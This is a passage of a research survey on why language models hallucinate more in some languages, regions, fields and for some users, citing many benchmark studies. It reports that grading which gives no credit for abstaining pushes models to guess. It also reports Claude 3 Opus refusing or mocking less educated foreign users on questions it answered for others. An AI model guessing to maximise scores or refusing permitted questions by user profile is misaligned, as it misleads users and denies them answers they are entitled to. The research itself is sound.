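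The bound holds with at least 99% probability under strict conditions: the training text must contain no errors, and each correct answer must be random, independent of the others and possible to write in only one way. An earlier version, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, did not cover questions or "I don't know" replies. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier version becomes vacuous for a large enough corpus without an extra assumption about how regularly facts occur.

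Suppose language A has 100 times as many birthday statements as language B, and 20% of the statements in A appear only once, compared with 60% in B.

| | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples (*N*) | 100 million | 1 million |
| Single-appearance share (*s*) | 20% | 60% |
| Deduction for 2/*E* | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| Deduction for sample size | 1.5 points | 11.8 points |
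| Minimum error rate, if *δ* = 0 | 18.0% | 47.7% |

The deduction for sample size grows as the corpus shrinks. With only 10,000 examples it would be 90 points, too large for the bound to give any information about B. The paper also proves that some calibrated method could keep errors to about 20% in A and 61% in B, so for large corpora the single-appearance share is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated base model can achieve.

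*s* is a share of training examples, not of facts. If 100 statements cover 20 people mentioned once each and 10 people mentioned eight times each, two-thirds of the people appear only once, but *s* is 20% because those people account for only 20 of the 100 statements.

The theorem does not justify applying the bound to each language separately, because it covers one body of text and one model. Pooling A and B gives a single-appearance share of 20.4%, from which the theorem sets a minimum for the overall error rate but does not determine how the errors divide between the languages. Getting 48% for B alone requires assuming that the model is calibrated within B and learns nothing about B's people from text in A. If a birthday appears once in B and fifty times in A, a model that shared facts perfectly between languages would recall it well in both.

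There is good evidence for the broader idea that models get rarer facts wrong more often. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, tested OLMo-7B, a model whose training text is public, on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. They measured how common each fact was by counting the training documents that mention both halves of it, such as "France" and "Paris". The share of facts the model recalled correlated strongly with the logarithm of that count (*r* = 0.93). The count was less reliable for predicting whether the model would recall an individual fact. Even with the best cut-off for each language, the predictions were correct for 60% of facts in Spanish, the lowest figure, and 84% in Greek, the highest. The English figure was 82%, barely better than the 80% or so that would come from assuming the model recalls every fact.

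That is a correlation, and common facts may be easier for other reasons. To test whether frequency was the cause, Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) invented 2,048 facts, such as what an imaginary company sells, and controlled how often each appeared in pretraining (*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*). Models scored at about chance on facts they had never seen, and accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of appearances.

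Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, tested what happens when real facts are removed from a model's training text. They trained a small English model further on Persian text and tested it on 500 facts, with five answer options for each. With the full Persian text, its accuracy in Persian was 46.6%. When they removed every Persian sentence that mentioned the subjects of those facts, accuracy fell to 32.4%. It was 47.2% when they removed a similar amount of other text, so the drop came from losing those particular sentences.

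In the largest models, a fact's rarity may more often make it hard to recall than prevent it from being stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the original passage up to where the fact appears. By this test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, yet without step-by-step reasoning they could not reliably answer questions about 25% to 33% of them. Storage rates for popular and obscure facts differed by only a few percentage points, but recall rates often differed by more than 25.

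The test for knowing a fact was stricter than the test for storing it, which widens the difference. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tasks, but as known only if the model answered all four questions correctly, including two that gave the answer and asked for the subject. Calderon and colleagues also didn't compare languages. Still, their result makes it risky to treat a wrong answer in Yorùbá as proof that the model was never trained on the fact.

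### Grading that rewards guessing

A gap in a model's knowledge leads to a hallucination only if the model answers anyway. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that developers encourage this by optimising models for tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average and an abstention scores nothing, so a model gets the best average score by never abstaining. The paper examined ten popular benchmarks, of which nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

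The proposed remedy is to state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If the penalty is *t*/(1 − *t*) points, answering scores better on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above *t*. With a nine-point penalty, for example, a model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure.

The paper's argument suggests how a gap in knowledge between languages becomes a gap in hallucination, though the paper does not discuss language differences. Suppose a model knows 80 of 100 answers in language A and 40 in language B, and one in ten of its guesses is right. If it guesses whenever it doesn't know, it gives 18 false answers in A and 54 in B. If it abstained whenever it didn't know, it would give no false answers in either language, but B's speakers would get half as many answers as A's. The argument about scores is a proof, but the claim that such scoring made today's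 models guess is inferred from how developers work. The paper reports no experiment that trains the same model under two scoring rules.

### Facts that don't cross between languages

*ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test described in the previous section, in which each question rests on an article found in only one language's Wikipedia. One example is which German actor usually dubs Brad Pitt, a fact that German sources cover well and sources in other languages hardly mention. After human annotators checked the questions and translations, 384 questions remained, each in 12 languages, for a total of 4,608 items.

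The test has two scores. Overall success is the share of items that a model gets right both in the article's language and in the language of the question. The transfer score is the same share among only the items that the model gets right in the article's language.

| Model | Overall success | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 41.6% | 65.0% |
| GPT-4o | 38.8% | 67.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.4% | 60.8% |
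| Gemma 2 9B | 8.7% | 40.3% |
| Olmo 2 7B | 1.6% | 17.2% |

Dividing one score by the other shows that Gemini 2.0 Pro answered about 64% of the questions correctly in the article's own language. It failed to answer about a third of those correctly when the language changed. Newer models do better but still miss many. In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered about 51% of the questions correctly in both languages.

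The test assumes that a fact with no article in a language is rare in that language's training text. Nobody outside the companies can check this for commercial models. But if such facts were common in that text, transfer between languages would look easier than it is, so a wrong assumption here can't explain the losses.

Models sometimes fail to recall facts they have stored, and a hint can help. When Goldman and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash only which language a fact came from, its transfer score rose from 62% to 70%. Adding the article's title raised it to 76%. The name of a language doesn't reveal the answer, so the model must already have stored at least some of the facts it had failed to recall. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) reports that trying a question through several languages also improved recall in every model tested.

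Models transfer facts most easily between languages that share a script. Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer score was 100% from German to Indonesian, which are unrelated but both use the Latin alphabet, and 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese. Scores for individual pairs are unreliable because only 16 questions came from German and 28 from Portuguese. However, *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn, 2026) found the same pattern in five newer open models. After the researchers controlled for question difficulty and how well each model reads each language, a shared script was associated with 12 to 13 more correct answers per 100, while belonging to the same language family made no significant difference.

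This too is a correlation, and translators may find rare names harder to write in another script, which would make the questions worse. So Bandarkar and colleagues intervened by starting each model's reasoning with the key name in its original spelling. For Qwen3-235B, this raised accuracy from 26.1% to 28.6% on questions that crossed scripts and left it at 32.7% on the rest, closing more than a third of the gap between the two groups. Piratla and colleagues put the original name into the question itself and recovered 60% to 70% of the loss in Gemini 2.0 models. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in recognising who or what the question is about.

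An experiment by Oji and colleagues shows that knowledge transfer from English to Persian is limited. They removed sentences mentioning certain subjects from the Persian training text, so anything the model knew about those subjects had to come from English. The model then chose the right Persian answer for 39.9% of the facts it knew in English and 24.4% of those it didn't, so some knowledge did transfer. With the full Persian text, it chose correctly for 59.7% of the facts it knew in English. Facts whose subjects appeared fewer than 1,000 times in English hardly transferred at all. Even for subjects with between one and ten million English mentions, the model got only 51% right in Persian, against 82% with the full text. Removing the sentences caused the drop in accuracy, but the link between accuracy and the number of English mentions is a correlation.

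### Where recall goes wrong inside the model

A language model processes text through a series of layers and produces a word only after the last layer. Researchers can apply the final word-choosing step to an earlier layer to see which word the model would produce if it stopped there. Results from this technique, called the logit lens, suggest that many models find an answer in English, or in something close to English, before switching to the user's language.

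In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) used it on LLaMA2-7B and the much smaller BLOOM-560M. When they asked LLaMA2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada, "Ottawa" ranked first in the middle layers, but the final answer was the Chinese word for Toronto. They concluded that the main failure was in the switch between languages. To test this, they fitted a simple linear shortcut to replace the last layers. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in LLaMA2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM. This is causal evidence that the last layers were spoiling some correct answers, because replacing those layers improved accuracy.

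*Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that most failures happened earlier. The study tested Llama-3.2-3B on 2,862 facts in six languages. In 78.3% of the model's errors, the right English answer never ranked first in the middle layers. In the other 21.7%, it did rank first there, but the model still gave a wrong answer.

The two results conflict less than they appear to. Wang and colleagues studied cases where the model was right in English and wrong in another language, which excluded facts it had never learned. Lu and colleagues counted all errors, including those on facts the model may not have learned in any language. Their 78.3% therefore combines errors on facts the model hadn't learned with errors on facts it had learned but failed to retrieve.

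Lu and colleagues showed that some of the gap between languages was failed retrieval. They computed how the model's internal activity differs between translating a word and recalling a fact, then added that difference during recall. This raised the share of correct English answers that the model converted into the right language from 40% to 68%. A second adjustment strengthened the earlier step, where the model finds the answer. Together, the two adjustments raised accuracy by an average of 19 points, and by 37.6 points in the language where the model did worst. All these models are small and date from 2022 to 2024, so larger ones may fail at other steps.

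Piratla and colleagues argue instead that the fact usually carries over to other languages, but the model is less confident in it. They asked five models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, the same ECLeKTic questions ten times each. Answers in foreign languages were more scattered, but for about 90% of questions their average was hard to distinguish from the average in the original language. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, answered correctly in Hindi that the sports organisation Kreeda Bharti dates from 1992, and its answers in other languages were spread around that year. Presenting each question along with five translations reduced the scatter and raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 24% to 36% and GPT-5's from 51% to 55%.

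The improvement is good evidence that the models contained more information than their single answers showed. The averages are weaker evidence, because a model with only the information that Kreeda Bharti was a modern Indian organisation might also produce years scattered around 1990. Scatter also doesn't explain why the model's confidence is lower in some languages, as Piratla and colleagues acknowledge. Under either account, someone who asks once and gets 1975 has received a false answer.

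### Longer text and separate tokens

Splitting text into tokens could make a model perform worse in a language for two reasons that are easy to confuse. The same sentence may take more tokens than in English, or the language may use tokens that it doesn't share with English. The experiments by Gaber and colleagues separate these two effects.

They measured how much one appearance of an invented fact in one language helps a model answer in the other, as a percentage of what an appearance in the answer's own language is worth. To estimate this, they fitted

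accuracy in A = *α* + *β*<sub>A</sub>*N*<sub>A</sub> + *β*<sub>B</sub>*N*<sub>B</sub>

where *N*<sub>A</sub> and *N*<sub>B</sub> are the numbers of appearances in each language. The score is 100 × *β*<sub>B</sub>/*β*<sub>A</sub>, averaged over both directions. For a model with 360 million parameters trained on English and Arabic, it was 0.9%. On this estimate, a fact would need about 110 appearances in the other language to match one in the language of the question. At 7 billion parameters, the score was 5.9%.

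English and Arabic differ in more than their tokens, so the team then trained a model on two copies of English. Both copies split words in the same places, but matching tokens had different identity numbers. Nothing else differed, and the score was −2.6%, which is indistinguishable from zero. Separate tokens alone are therefore enough to stop facts from crossing. When matching tokens shared half of the numbers that represent them inside the model, the score rose to 82.7%.

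In the reverse experiment, the team replaced each Arabic word with an English word of the same meaning, keeping Arabic grammar and word order. The smaller model's score rose from 0.9% to 12.6%, and for Russian it rose from 1.9% to 23.3%. Transfer improved even though the Arabic text now took about 30% more tokens, so longer text can't be what blocks it. Writing Arabic in Latin letters, without matching the meanings, made almost no difference (−0.3%). That result suggests the advantage of a shared script comes more from shared words and names than from the letters themselves.

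This is the strongest causal evidence for any of the proposed explanations, but it has limits. Matching the words left most of the gap, and at 7 billion parameters it raised the score only from 5.9% to 12.5%. These scores are also far below ECLeKTic's 65%, partly because the two tests measure different things. If one appearance in English counts for a hundredth as much as one in Arabic, a model could still recall in Arabic a fact that appears thousands of times in English.

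Extra tokens may also cause errors by reducing how much text a model sees in training. If text takes 30% more tokens, a fixed budget of training tokens covers 23% fewer documents, and each fact in them appears less often. That follows from arithmetic, but Gaber and colleagues did not test how much it adds to errors.

### Limited capacity

A model has a fixed number of parameters, so facts in a hundred languages might compete for space. The problem would be worse if the model stored the same fact separately for each language, and the results with two copies of English suggest this can happen. Larger models lose less performance outside English, as the results for Anthropic's four models showed, but they usually differ from smaller ones in training as well as size.

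Goldman and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of size by testing seven models from one family, Qwen 2.5, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Overall success kept rising with size. The transfer score rose quickly up to 14 billion parameters, but the fivefold increase from there to 72 billion added only about 7 points. The largest models improved mainly because they knew more facts in each fact's own language. Calderon and colleagues also found that increasing model size improved the storage of facts more reliably than their recall.

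In Gaber and colleagues' experiments, the larger model shared more between English and Arabic but not between the two copies of English. The larger model was also trained on more text, so the increased sharing with Arabic can't be credited to capacity alone. The experiments showed no sign that the languages crowded each other out. A model trained half on Arabic and half on English predicted English text slightly better than one trained on the English half alone. However, two languages may be too few to cause a shortage of capacity, and the correlation between hallucination and the number of supported languages is too weak to settle whether crowding is a cause.

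### Post-training mostly in English

If developers teach a model to answer questions mainly with English examples, it may learn to retrieve facts and admit ignorance better in English than in other languages. This training can also change how confident the model sounds. But it can't fully explain the gaps between languages, because large gaps already appear in the models of Gaber, Oji and Liu and their colleagues, which had only been pretrained.

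Later training can reduce the gaps a little, but it can also make some errors more common. Bandarkar and colleagues trained two models on a few hundred examples of reasoning about how a name might have changed in translation. Qwen3-30B's accuracy on ECLeKTic rose from 18.1% to 18.9%, with larger gains on questions that crossed scripts. In *PolyFact* (2026), reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, made incoherent answers less common across languages. But further training on the dataset made the model more likely to answer in the wrong language when the answer was a proper noun.

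These studies changed post-training directly, so they show that it can affect recall across languages. They don't show that English post-training created the gap, because changing post-training could also narrow a gap that had another cause. To test that, researchers would have to give copies of one base model the same post-training in different mixtures of languages and compare their false answers and abstentions, which none of these studies did.

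## Errors about less documented places, fields and people

Models also make more errors about some subjects than others even when every question is in English. They tend to do worst on the countries, laws and people that have been written about least, as they do on rare facts in general. Error rates may also differ because a rule changed after the model was trained, or because a benchmark grades some fields more strictly than others.

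### The same statistics for every country

Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, made an early measurement of how well models recall facts about different countries. They chose 11 statistics that the World Bank publishes for nearly every country, including population, unemployment and access to electricity, and asked 20 models from 2023 for each figure. That came to 2,225 questions per model. They scored each answer by its relative error:

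error = |*a* − *b*| / max(*a*, *b*)

Here *a* is the model's figure and *b* is the World Bank's average over the past three years. An exact answer scores 0, and one that is double or half the true figure scores 0.5.

The average error was 0.32 for both North America and the region of Europe and Central Asia, but 0.46 for sub-Saharan Africa. It was 0.35 for high-income countries and 0.48 for low-income ones. Every model had a gap of at least 0.1 between its best and worst regions. The 15 countries with the largest errors were all low-income, and the 15 with the smallest were all high-income.

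Part of the gap may come from the scoring. If a country emits 0.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person and a model answers 0.2, the error is scored as 0.5. Being off by the same 0.1 tonnes for a country that emits 15 tonnes per person would score less than 0.01. A model can also get electricity access right for almost any rich country by answering 100%, without knowing anything about the country. These effects can't explain the whole pattern, because rich countries have the tiny figures on maternal mortality, and gaps appeared on almost all of the 11 statistics. The scores also leave out the 11% of replies with no usable number, so they don't show whether models declined to answer more often about some regions.

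Outdated figures explain little of the error. Thirteen of the 20 models matched the 2021 figures best, so some were slightly out of date. But even in an extreme case, comparing a model's answers with 2022 figures instead of 2021 figures raised its error only from 0.50 to 0.54.

Moayeri and colleagues suspect that thin training data is the main cause, though they didn't test this. The World Bank publishes the figures for poor countries too, but they are probably repeated less often. Far more web pages mention the population of France than that of Chad, and the single-appearance bound also depends on how often a fact appears. One result supports their guess. When a model from the company Cohere could search the web, its average error fell from 0.42 to 0.23, and the gap between income groups fell from 0.15 to 0.02. If published figures for poor countries were too inconsistent to get right, search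 would probably have left a larger gap.

Later benchmarks found similar gaps but used different questions for each place. *TiEBe* (2025) has more than 23,000 questions about notable events in 23 regions, and every model tested had large regional differences in recall. In *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (2025), every model judged statements from the Global North more accurately than those from the Global South. In *ListQA* (2026), which requires answers in the form of lists, models of all sizes did worst on African and Asian content and best on content from the Americas and Europe. However, 78% of the dataset is North American, so poor results on Africa barely affect a model's overall score.

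Some of these gaps could reflect harder questions, because the events, statements and lists tested differ from place to place. Afolabi and colleagues avoided that problem by asking for the same statistics about each country, and the 2026 models they tested still did much worse on Nigeria than on Britain or the United States, even in English. The regional gap therefore persists in models newer than those of 2023, at least for detailed statistics.

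### The same legal problem in three cities

Law is harder to compare across places, because legal systems divide up their rules differently. Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025), in *Place Matters*, started from people's problems instead of statutes. They took 100 requests for legal advice from Reddit, removed anything that revealed the location, and told late-2024 versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro that each problem arose in Los Angeles, London or Sydney.

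Each model had to answer the question, cite the exact provision that supported its answer and summarise that provision. It did this ten times per question, and the researchers kept the most common reply. Two lawyers then looked up the provisions and marked the summaries. They called an error minor if the summary was still right in most essential respects, and major otherwise.

Hallucinations of either kind appeared in 45% of replies about Los Angeles, 55% about London and 61% about Sydney. The rate of major hallucinations differed more between the cities, at 24%, 37% and 46% respectively. All three models did best on Los Angeles, though GPT-4o did slightly worse on London than on Sydney.

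These rates measure errors in the cited provision, and the citation can be less accurate than the advice. One model, asked how long a Californian landlord can keep a deposit, correctly answered 21 days but made the minor error of citing subsection (g)(1) of the statute instead of (h)(1). At the other extreme, a reply about a defendant who flees before a hearing in Sydney cited a provision that deals with offenders challenging the loss of their parole.

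The size of the gap depended on the type of law. The table gives the share of replies that contained any hallucination, out of 75 replies for each combination.

| | Los Angeles | London | Sydney |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | 43% | 48% | 41% |
| Family | 43% | 55% | 56% |
| Crime and traffic | 41% | 55% | 68% |
| Housing | 55% | 61% | 79% |

The models did about as well on employment for Sydney as for Los Angeles. Australia regulates employment mainly through a federal law, the Fair Work Act, while housing law comes from the state of New South Wales. Replies that cited the Fair Work Act contained a hallucination 39% of the time, while all 32 replies that cited the state's Residential Tenancies Act contained one.

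Curran and colleagues suggest that laws covering more people get more discussion online. California has 39 million people and New South Wales has 8 million. The contrast within Australia is good evidence, because the city, the language and the models were the same, but it is still a correlation. The models also got all 32 replies wrong, which suggests a more specific problem as well. Victoria, South Australia and Ontario each have a Residential Tenancies Act too, with different section numbers, so the models may have mixed up the acts.

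Some of the errors may also come from outdated rules. The lawyers compared each reply with the current law online, and they didn't label provisions that had moved or changed separately from ones that a model had made up. The deposit citation, for example, could use an older numbering, since amendments often shift subsections. More documentation might not help with such errors, because most writing about a law may describe the earlier version.

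The number of separate laws was a weaker predictor. The models cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles, where a few large codes cover most problems, 62 for Sydney and 78 for London, yet London did not have the worst results. The best predictor was how consistently a model replied. Hallucination rates fell steadily as more of the ten replies were identical, with a rank correlation of −0.89. That figure compares average rates at each level of consistency, so consistency would be less reliable for judging any single reply.

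Abstentions also affect this comparison. Of Gemini's 300 answers, 75 stated that no written law applied, compared with one of Claude's on the same questions. The two models can't both be right where they disagree, but the study counted none of these replies as hallucinations. Gemini's hallucination rate was therefore 53% of all its answers, between GPT-4o's 52% and Claude's 56%. Among answers that cited a law, it was 71%, compared with 54% for GPT-4o and 56% for Claude.

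### Comparing law, medicine, science and software

AA-Omniscience counts abstentions separately and covers all four of these fields, plus business and the humanities. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version in late 2026, leaves out questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score (percentage right minus percentage wrong), 67. It answers 79% of the questions correctly, so it gets about 12% wrong. In November 2025, the best net score on the original questions was 4.8.

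Fable still gives a false answer to more than half of the questions it doesn't get right (12 of 21 points). Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rate on that measure, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that rarely guesses, is next at 8%.

The benchmark is better for choosing a model within a field than for ranking the fields. Artificial Analysis charts each field's results on a scale from the worst model in that field to the best, so a model can look strong in law because its rivals are weak there, even if it makes more errors in law than in medicine. When Jackson and colleagues first published the benchmark, Claude 4.1 Opus led in law and software, Grok 4 in health and science, and GPT-5.1 in business.

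Even raw scores would not show which field is most prone to hallucination, because the benchmark deliberately uses hard questions. Jackson and colleagues tried candidate questions on models from many companies and used the results to keep the set difficult. Such filtering can reverse the ranking of fields.

| | Medicine | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 800, with 95% right | 500, with 95% right |
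| Hard questions | 200, with 20% right | 500, with 30% right |
| Accuracy on all questions | 80% | 62.5% |
| Accuracy on hard questions only | 20% | 30% |

The model is more reliable on medicine than on law overall, but a benchmark of only the hard questions would rank law higher. Which ranking matters depends on what people ask. A patient's question about a common drug is more like the easy questions, and a specialist's may be more like the hard ones.

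Willingness to abstain also affects the ranking. If a model knows 80% of the answers in medicine and 40% in law, and in both fields guesses wrongly on half of the remaining questions and abstains on the others, it gives false answers to 10% of the medical questions and 30% of the legal ones. But AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate covers only questions the model did not get right, so it is 50% in both fields. A model trained to be especially cautious about medicine could have a low medical rate even if it knows little about the subject.

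The form of the answer also makes some fields harder. The grader's instructions accept a quantity if it matches to the last significant figure, so "100.2 million" passes when the reference answer is "100 million". Section and version numbers must match exactly. In one example from the instructions, "1.5" is wrong because the reference answer is version "1.5.0" of a software library. Such identifiers are common in law and software, so models probably lose more points for near misses in those fields. Outdated knowledge is a smaller problem on this benchmark, at least in its original version, where fewer than 2% of the questions relied on information that first became public in 2025.

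In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested models in longer conversations about legal cases, research, medical guidelines and programming. They told models to cite sources, then had software fetch those sources and check whether they supported each claim. Across the four fields, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated about 60% of the time without web search and 30% with it.

However, the unit of measurement differs between fields. In law, research and medicine, the rate is per claim. In programming, where sources are scarce, the grader judges the whole reply, looking for invented packages and functions. Ten sampled research answers contained an average of about 12 claims each. If each of 12 claims had an independent 5% chance of being false, 46% of replies would contain at least one false claim. A field graded by reply could therefore look nine times worse than one graded by claim, even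 if the model made things up equally often in both.

Fan and colleagues, like *HalluLens*, don't count outdated information as hallucination, so they could pass a reply that accurately cites a superseded medical guideline. An audit that compared replies with current practice would count that reply as an error, and the gap it found between medicine and other fields would depend on how quickly each field's rules change.

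### Who wrote which paper

Fields can be compared more fairly when models are asked the same question in each. *Dreaming Up Authors* (Zhong, Yirga and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the title and year of each of 9,108 scientific papers and asked who wrote it. The papers came from eight fields, with roughly equal numbers from each of 13 citation levels. For some of those levels, the table shows the share of names given that were wrong, averaged over the three models.

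| Citations | Wrong names |
|---|---|
| 0–2 | 98% |
| 33–64 | 93% |
| 257–512 | 80% |
| 1,025–2,048 | 58% |
| More than 4,096 | 24% |

More than half of the 1.9 million papers in the full collection have eight citations or fewer, so for a typical paper nearly every name the models give is wrong. The prompt made this worse by asking for a list of names and offering no way to decline. An assistant free to say "I don't know" might invent far fewer authors. The models also tended to give too many names. For papers with a single author, they listed 2.5 names on average, of which 2.3 were wrong.

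On a combined measure that also counts real authors the model left out, GPT-4o's error was 97% in materials science and 96% in chemistry, but 87% in computer science and 85% in physics. The ranking of fields was similar for all three models. A paper's citation count mattered much more than its field. After Zhong and colleagues controlled for field, year, number of authors and title length, the odds of an error fell by about a third with each doubling of citations, which would reduce an error rate of 90% to about 85%. Differences between fields accounted for only about 2% of the remaining variation.

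Citation counts are only a stand-in for how often a paper appears in training text. To check how well the two match, the researchers searched the open training corpus of OLMo 2 for each paper's title and first author. The average number of matches was 0.02 for papers with up to two citations and 661 for those with more than 4,096. But the median was zero at every citation level except the highest, partly because the search missed titles with different capitalisation or punctuation. The overall trend is convincing, but the count for any one paper is not very informative.

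Models can have information about thinly documented subjects. When GPT-4o chose a paper's author list from four options, it scored 79% after correction for guessing, even on papers with at most two citations. The score fell when the wrong options included a real collaborator of the first author, but it stayed well above chance. As with the facts in Calderon and colleagues' study, the models had often stored information they couldn't recall unaided.

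Some evidence also comes from inside the models. In Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, the researchers could estimate a paper's citation count from the model's internal activity before the model wrote the first name. Suppressing that signal increased errors on papers the model otherwise got right. This is causal evidence that the signal affects errors, but the signal's link to the training text is still a correlation.

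### Whose names models invent

Zhong and colleagues also checked whether some ethnic groups were over-represented among the invented names. They used software that guesses ethnicity from surnames, which is unreliable for individuals but usable for comparing large groups. Chinese names made up 16.2% of the names in the collection and 17.3% of the invented ones. Across 12 groups, the difference between the two distributions was detectable but tiny, with a Cramér's V of 0.031 to 0.035 (0 means no association and 1 a complete one).

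Counting each distinct invented surname only once made the skew larger, though still small (0.09 to 0.10). By this count, English and other Western names were 1.5 to 1.6 times as common as in the literature, and Korean and Japanese names were also over-represented. Russian names were 0.60 to 0.67 times as common. The models therefore used a narrower range of Russian surnames, but a reader would see invented names in roughly the same ethnic proportions as real ones.

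This analysis covers the names that models make up, so it can't show whether they make more errors about papers by Chinese or Russian researchers. That would require comparing error rates for real authors who are cited equally often. Even then, the grading could hide a real gap, because it accepts any name with the right surname and first initial, and a guess of "Y. Wang" is more likely to be right by luck than a guess with a rarer surname.

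It also doesn't test accuracy in biographies of women or members of minorities. A fair test would have to account for how much people have written about each subject. Suppose a model gets 10% of claims wrong about well-documented people and 40% about obscure ones, regardless of gender. If half of the men in a sample are well documented but only a fifth of the women are, the error rate is 25% for men and 34% for women. Matching men and women on documentation would remove the gap and show that the model is equally accurate about equally documented people. But someone who looks up the women in that sample would still read more false claims, so an audit should report both the matched and unmatched error rates.

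## How the answer changes with who seems to be asking

A model may answer the same question less accurately after reading something about the person asking. The largest effects were found in 2024 models, one of which lost 26 percentage points of accuracy on science questions after reading one particular user biography. The few tests of 2026 models found little sign of extra false statements, but some users got less complete answers than others.

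### Biographies placed before exam questions

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2026, first posted in 2024), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B on multiple-choice questions. They used 1,000 science exam questions from the SciQ dataset and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which invite answers that repeat common misconceptions. They asked every question both without a biography of the user and with a short one, varying the user's education, command of English and country.

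The table gives the percentage of correct answers in one of the comparisons. Within each country, the two biographies used very similar wording, listed the same hobbies, and differed only in education.

| | No biography | US, more educated | Iran, more educated | US, less educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ, GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| SciQ, Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |
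| SciQ, Llama 3-8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |
| TruthfulQA, GPT-4 | 81.0 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| TruthfulQA, Claude 3 Opus | 78.2 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.1 | 66.2 |
| TruthfulQA, Llama 3-8B | 44.1 | 48.5 | 48.4 | 45.7 | 50.1 |

On SciQ, Claude's score fell from 95.6% without a biography to 69.3% for the less educated Iranian user, while GPT-4's barely changed. Neither trait alone had much effect on Claude, which lost 4 points for the less educated American and less than 1 for the educated Iranian. Llama lost 12 to 23 points on SciQ with every biography, including 21 for the educated American, but scored slightly higher on TruthfulQA with all four.

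These figures count only right answers, so they don't separate false answers from refusals. Averaged over both sets of questions, Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when no biography was given and 3% to 4% for the other groups. GPT-4 refused less than 0.2% for every group and Llama less than 2%, so Llama's lower scores on SciQ came mostly from wrong answers.

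Claude lost accuracy both by refusing more questions and by getting more wrong. The paper pools refusals across biographies and question sets, so the 26-point fall cannot be divided exactly between the two causes, but a rough estimate is possible for the wider group. Across five biographies of less educated users from Iran and China, Claude's average accuracy on the two question sets fell from about 87% to 76%. If the pooled refusal rate applies to these five, refusals account for about 7 of the 11 points and extra wrong answers for the other 4. The share of attempted answers that were wrong would then have risen from about 10% to 15%.

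Poole-Dayan and colleagues found condescending, patronising or mocking language, including imitations of broken English, in 44% of the refusals they read from Claude to less educated users. In one refusal they quote, Claude told a user that the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Claude also refused to answer less educated users from Iran or Russia on certain topics, including nuclear power, anatomy, drugs and the September 11 attacks, although it answered the same questions correctly for other users.

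The results rest on very few biographies. Claude answered about 80% of SciQ questions correctly for two other less educated Iranian users, a man and a woman, some 11 points more than for the user in the table. The significance tests treat the questions as the sample, so they can show that a particular biography lowered accuracy but not that others like it would. The problem is worse for Llama, which scored 67% on SciQ after the machine-written biography of an educated American but 89% to 90% after biographies adapted from those of real PhD students and given American names. That difference is larger than any effect of education on Llama's SciQ scores.

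GPT-4 wrote many of the biographies when asked to describe someone "very uneducated" or someone who also "speaks poor English". Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that models exaggerate when they imitate people. In a better-controlled comparison that changed only the name in the biography, Claude was about 2 points less accurate on TruthfulQA for educated women than for educated men across three countries.

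The instructions also told the models to reply only with one of the answer choices. Like other multiple-choice tests, this one therefore doesn't show what the models would make up in their own words or whether they would add a useful warning.

All three models are now several generations old. None of the tests on 2026 models described below repeats this experiment, so it is unclear whether such biographies still lower exam scores.

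### Users with no connection to the question

Unrelated personal details can lower a model's accuracy even when they suggest nothing about the user's education or nationality. In *Who's Asking?*, Akpinar, Lee and colleagues (2025) put a brief description of the user before factual questions. Some descriptions were relevant to the question, such as a trainee biologist asking about a famous biologist. They chose others at random from a large collection, so an aspiring shipbroker might ask the same question.

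The effect was largest on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions answered yes, no or maybe. The table shows the percentage of right answers. The last column gives the change as a share of each model's score without a description.

| Model | No description | Related user | Unrelated user | Change for unrelated user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 40.2 | 47.6 | 18.1 | −55% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 45.0 | 48.2 | 36.0 | −20% |
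| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.2 | 55.0 | 44.1 | −17% |
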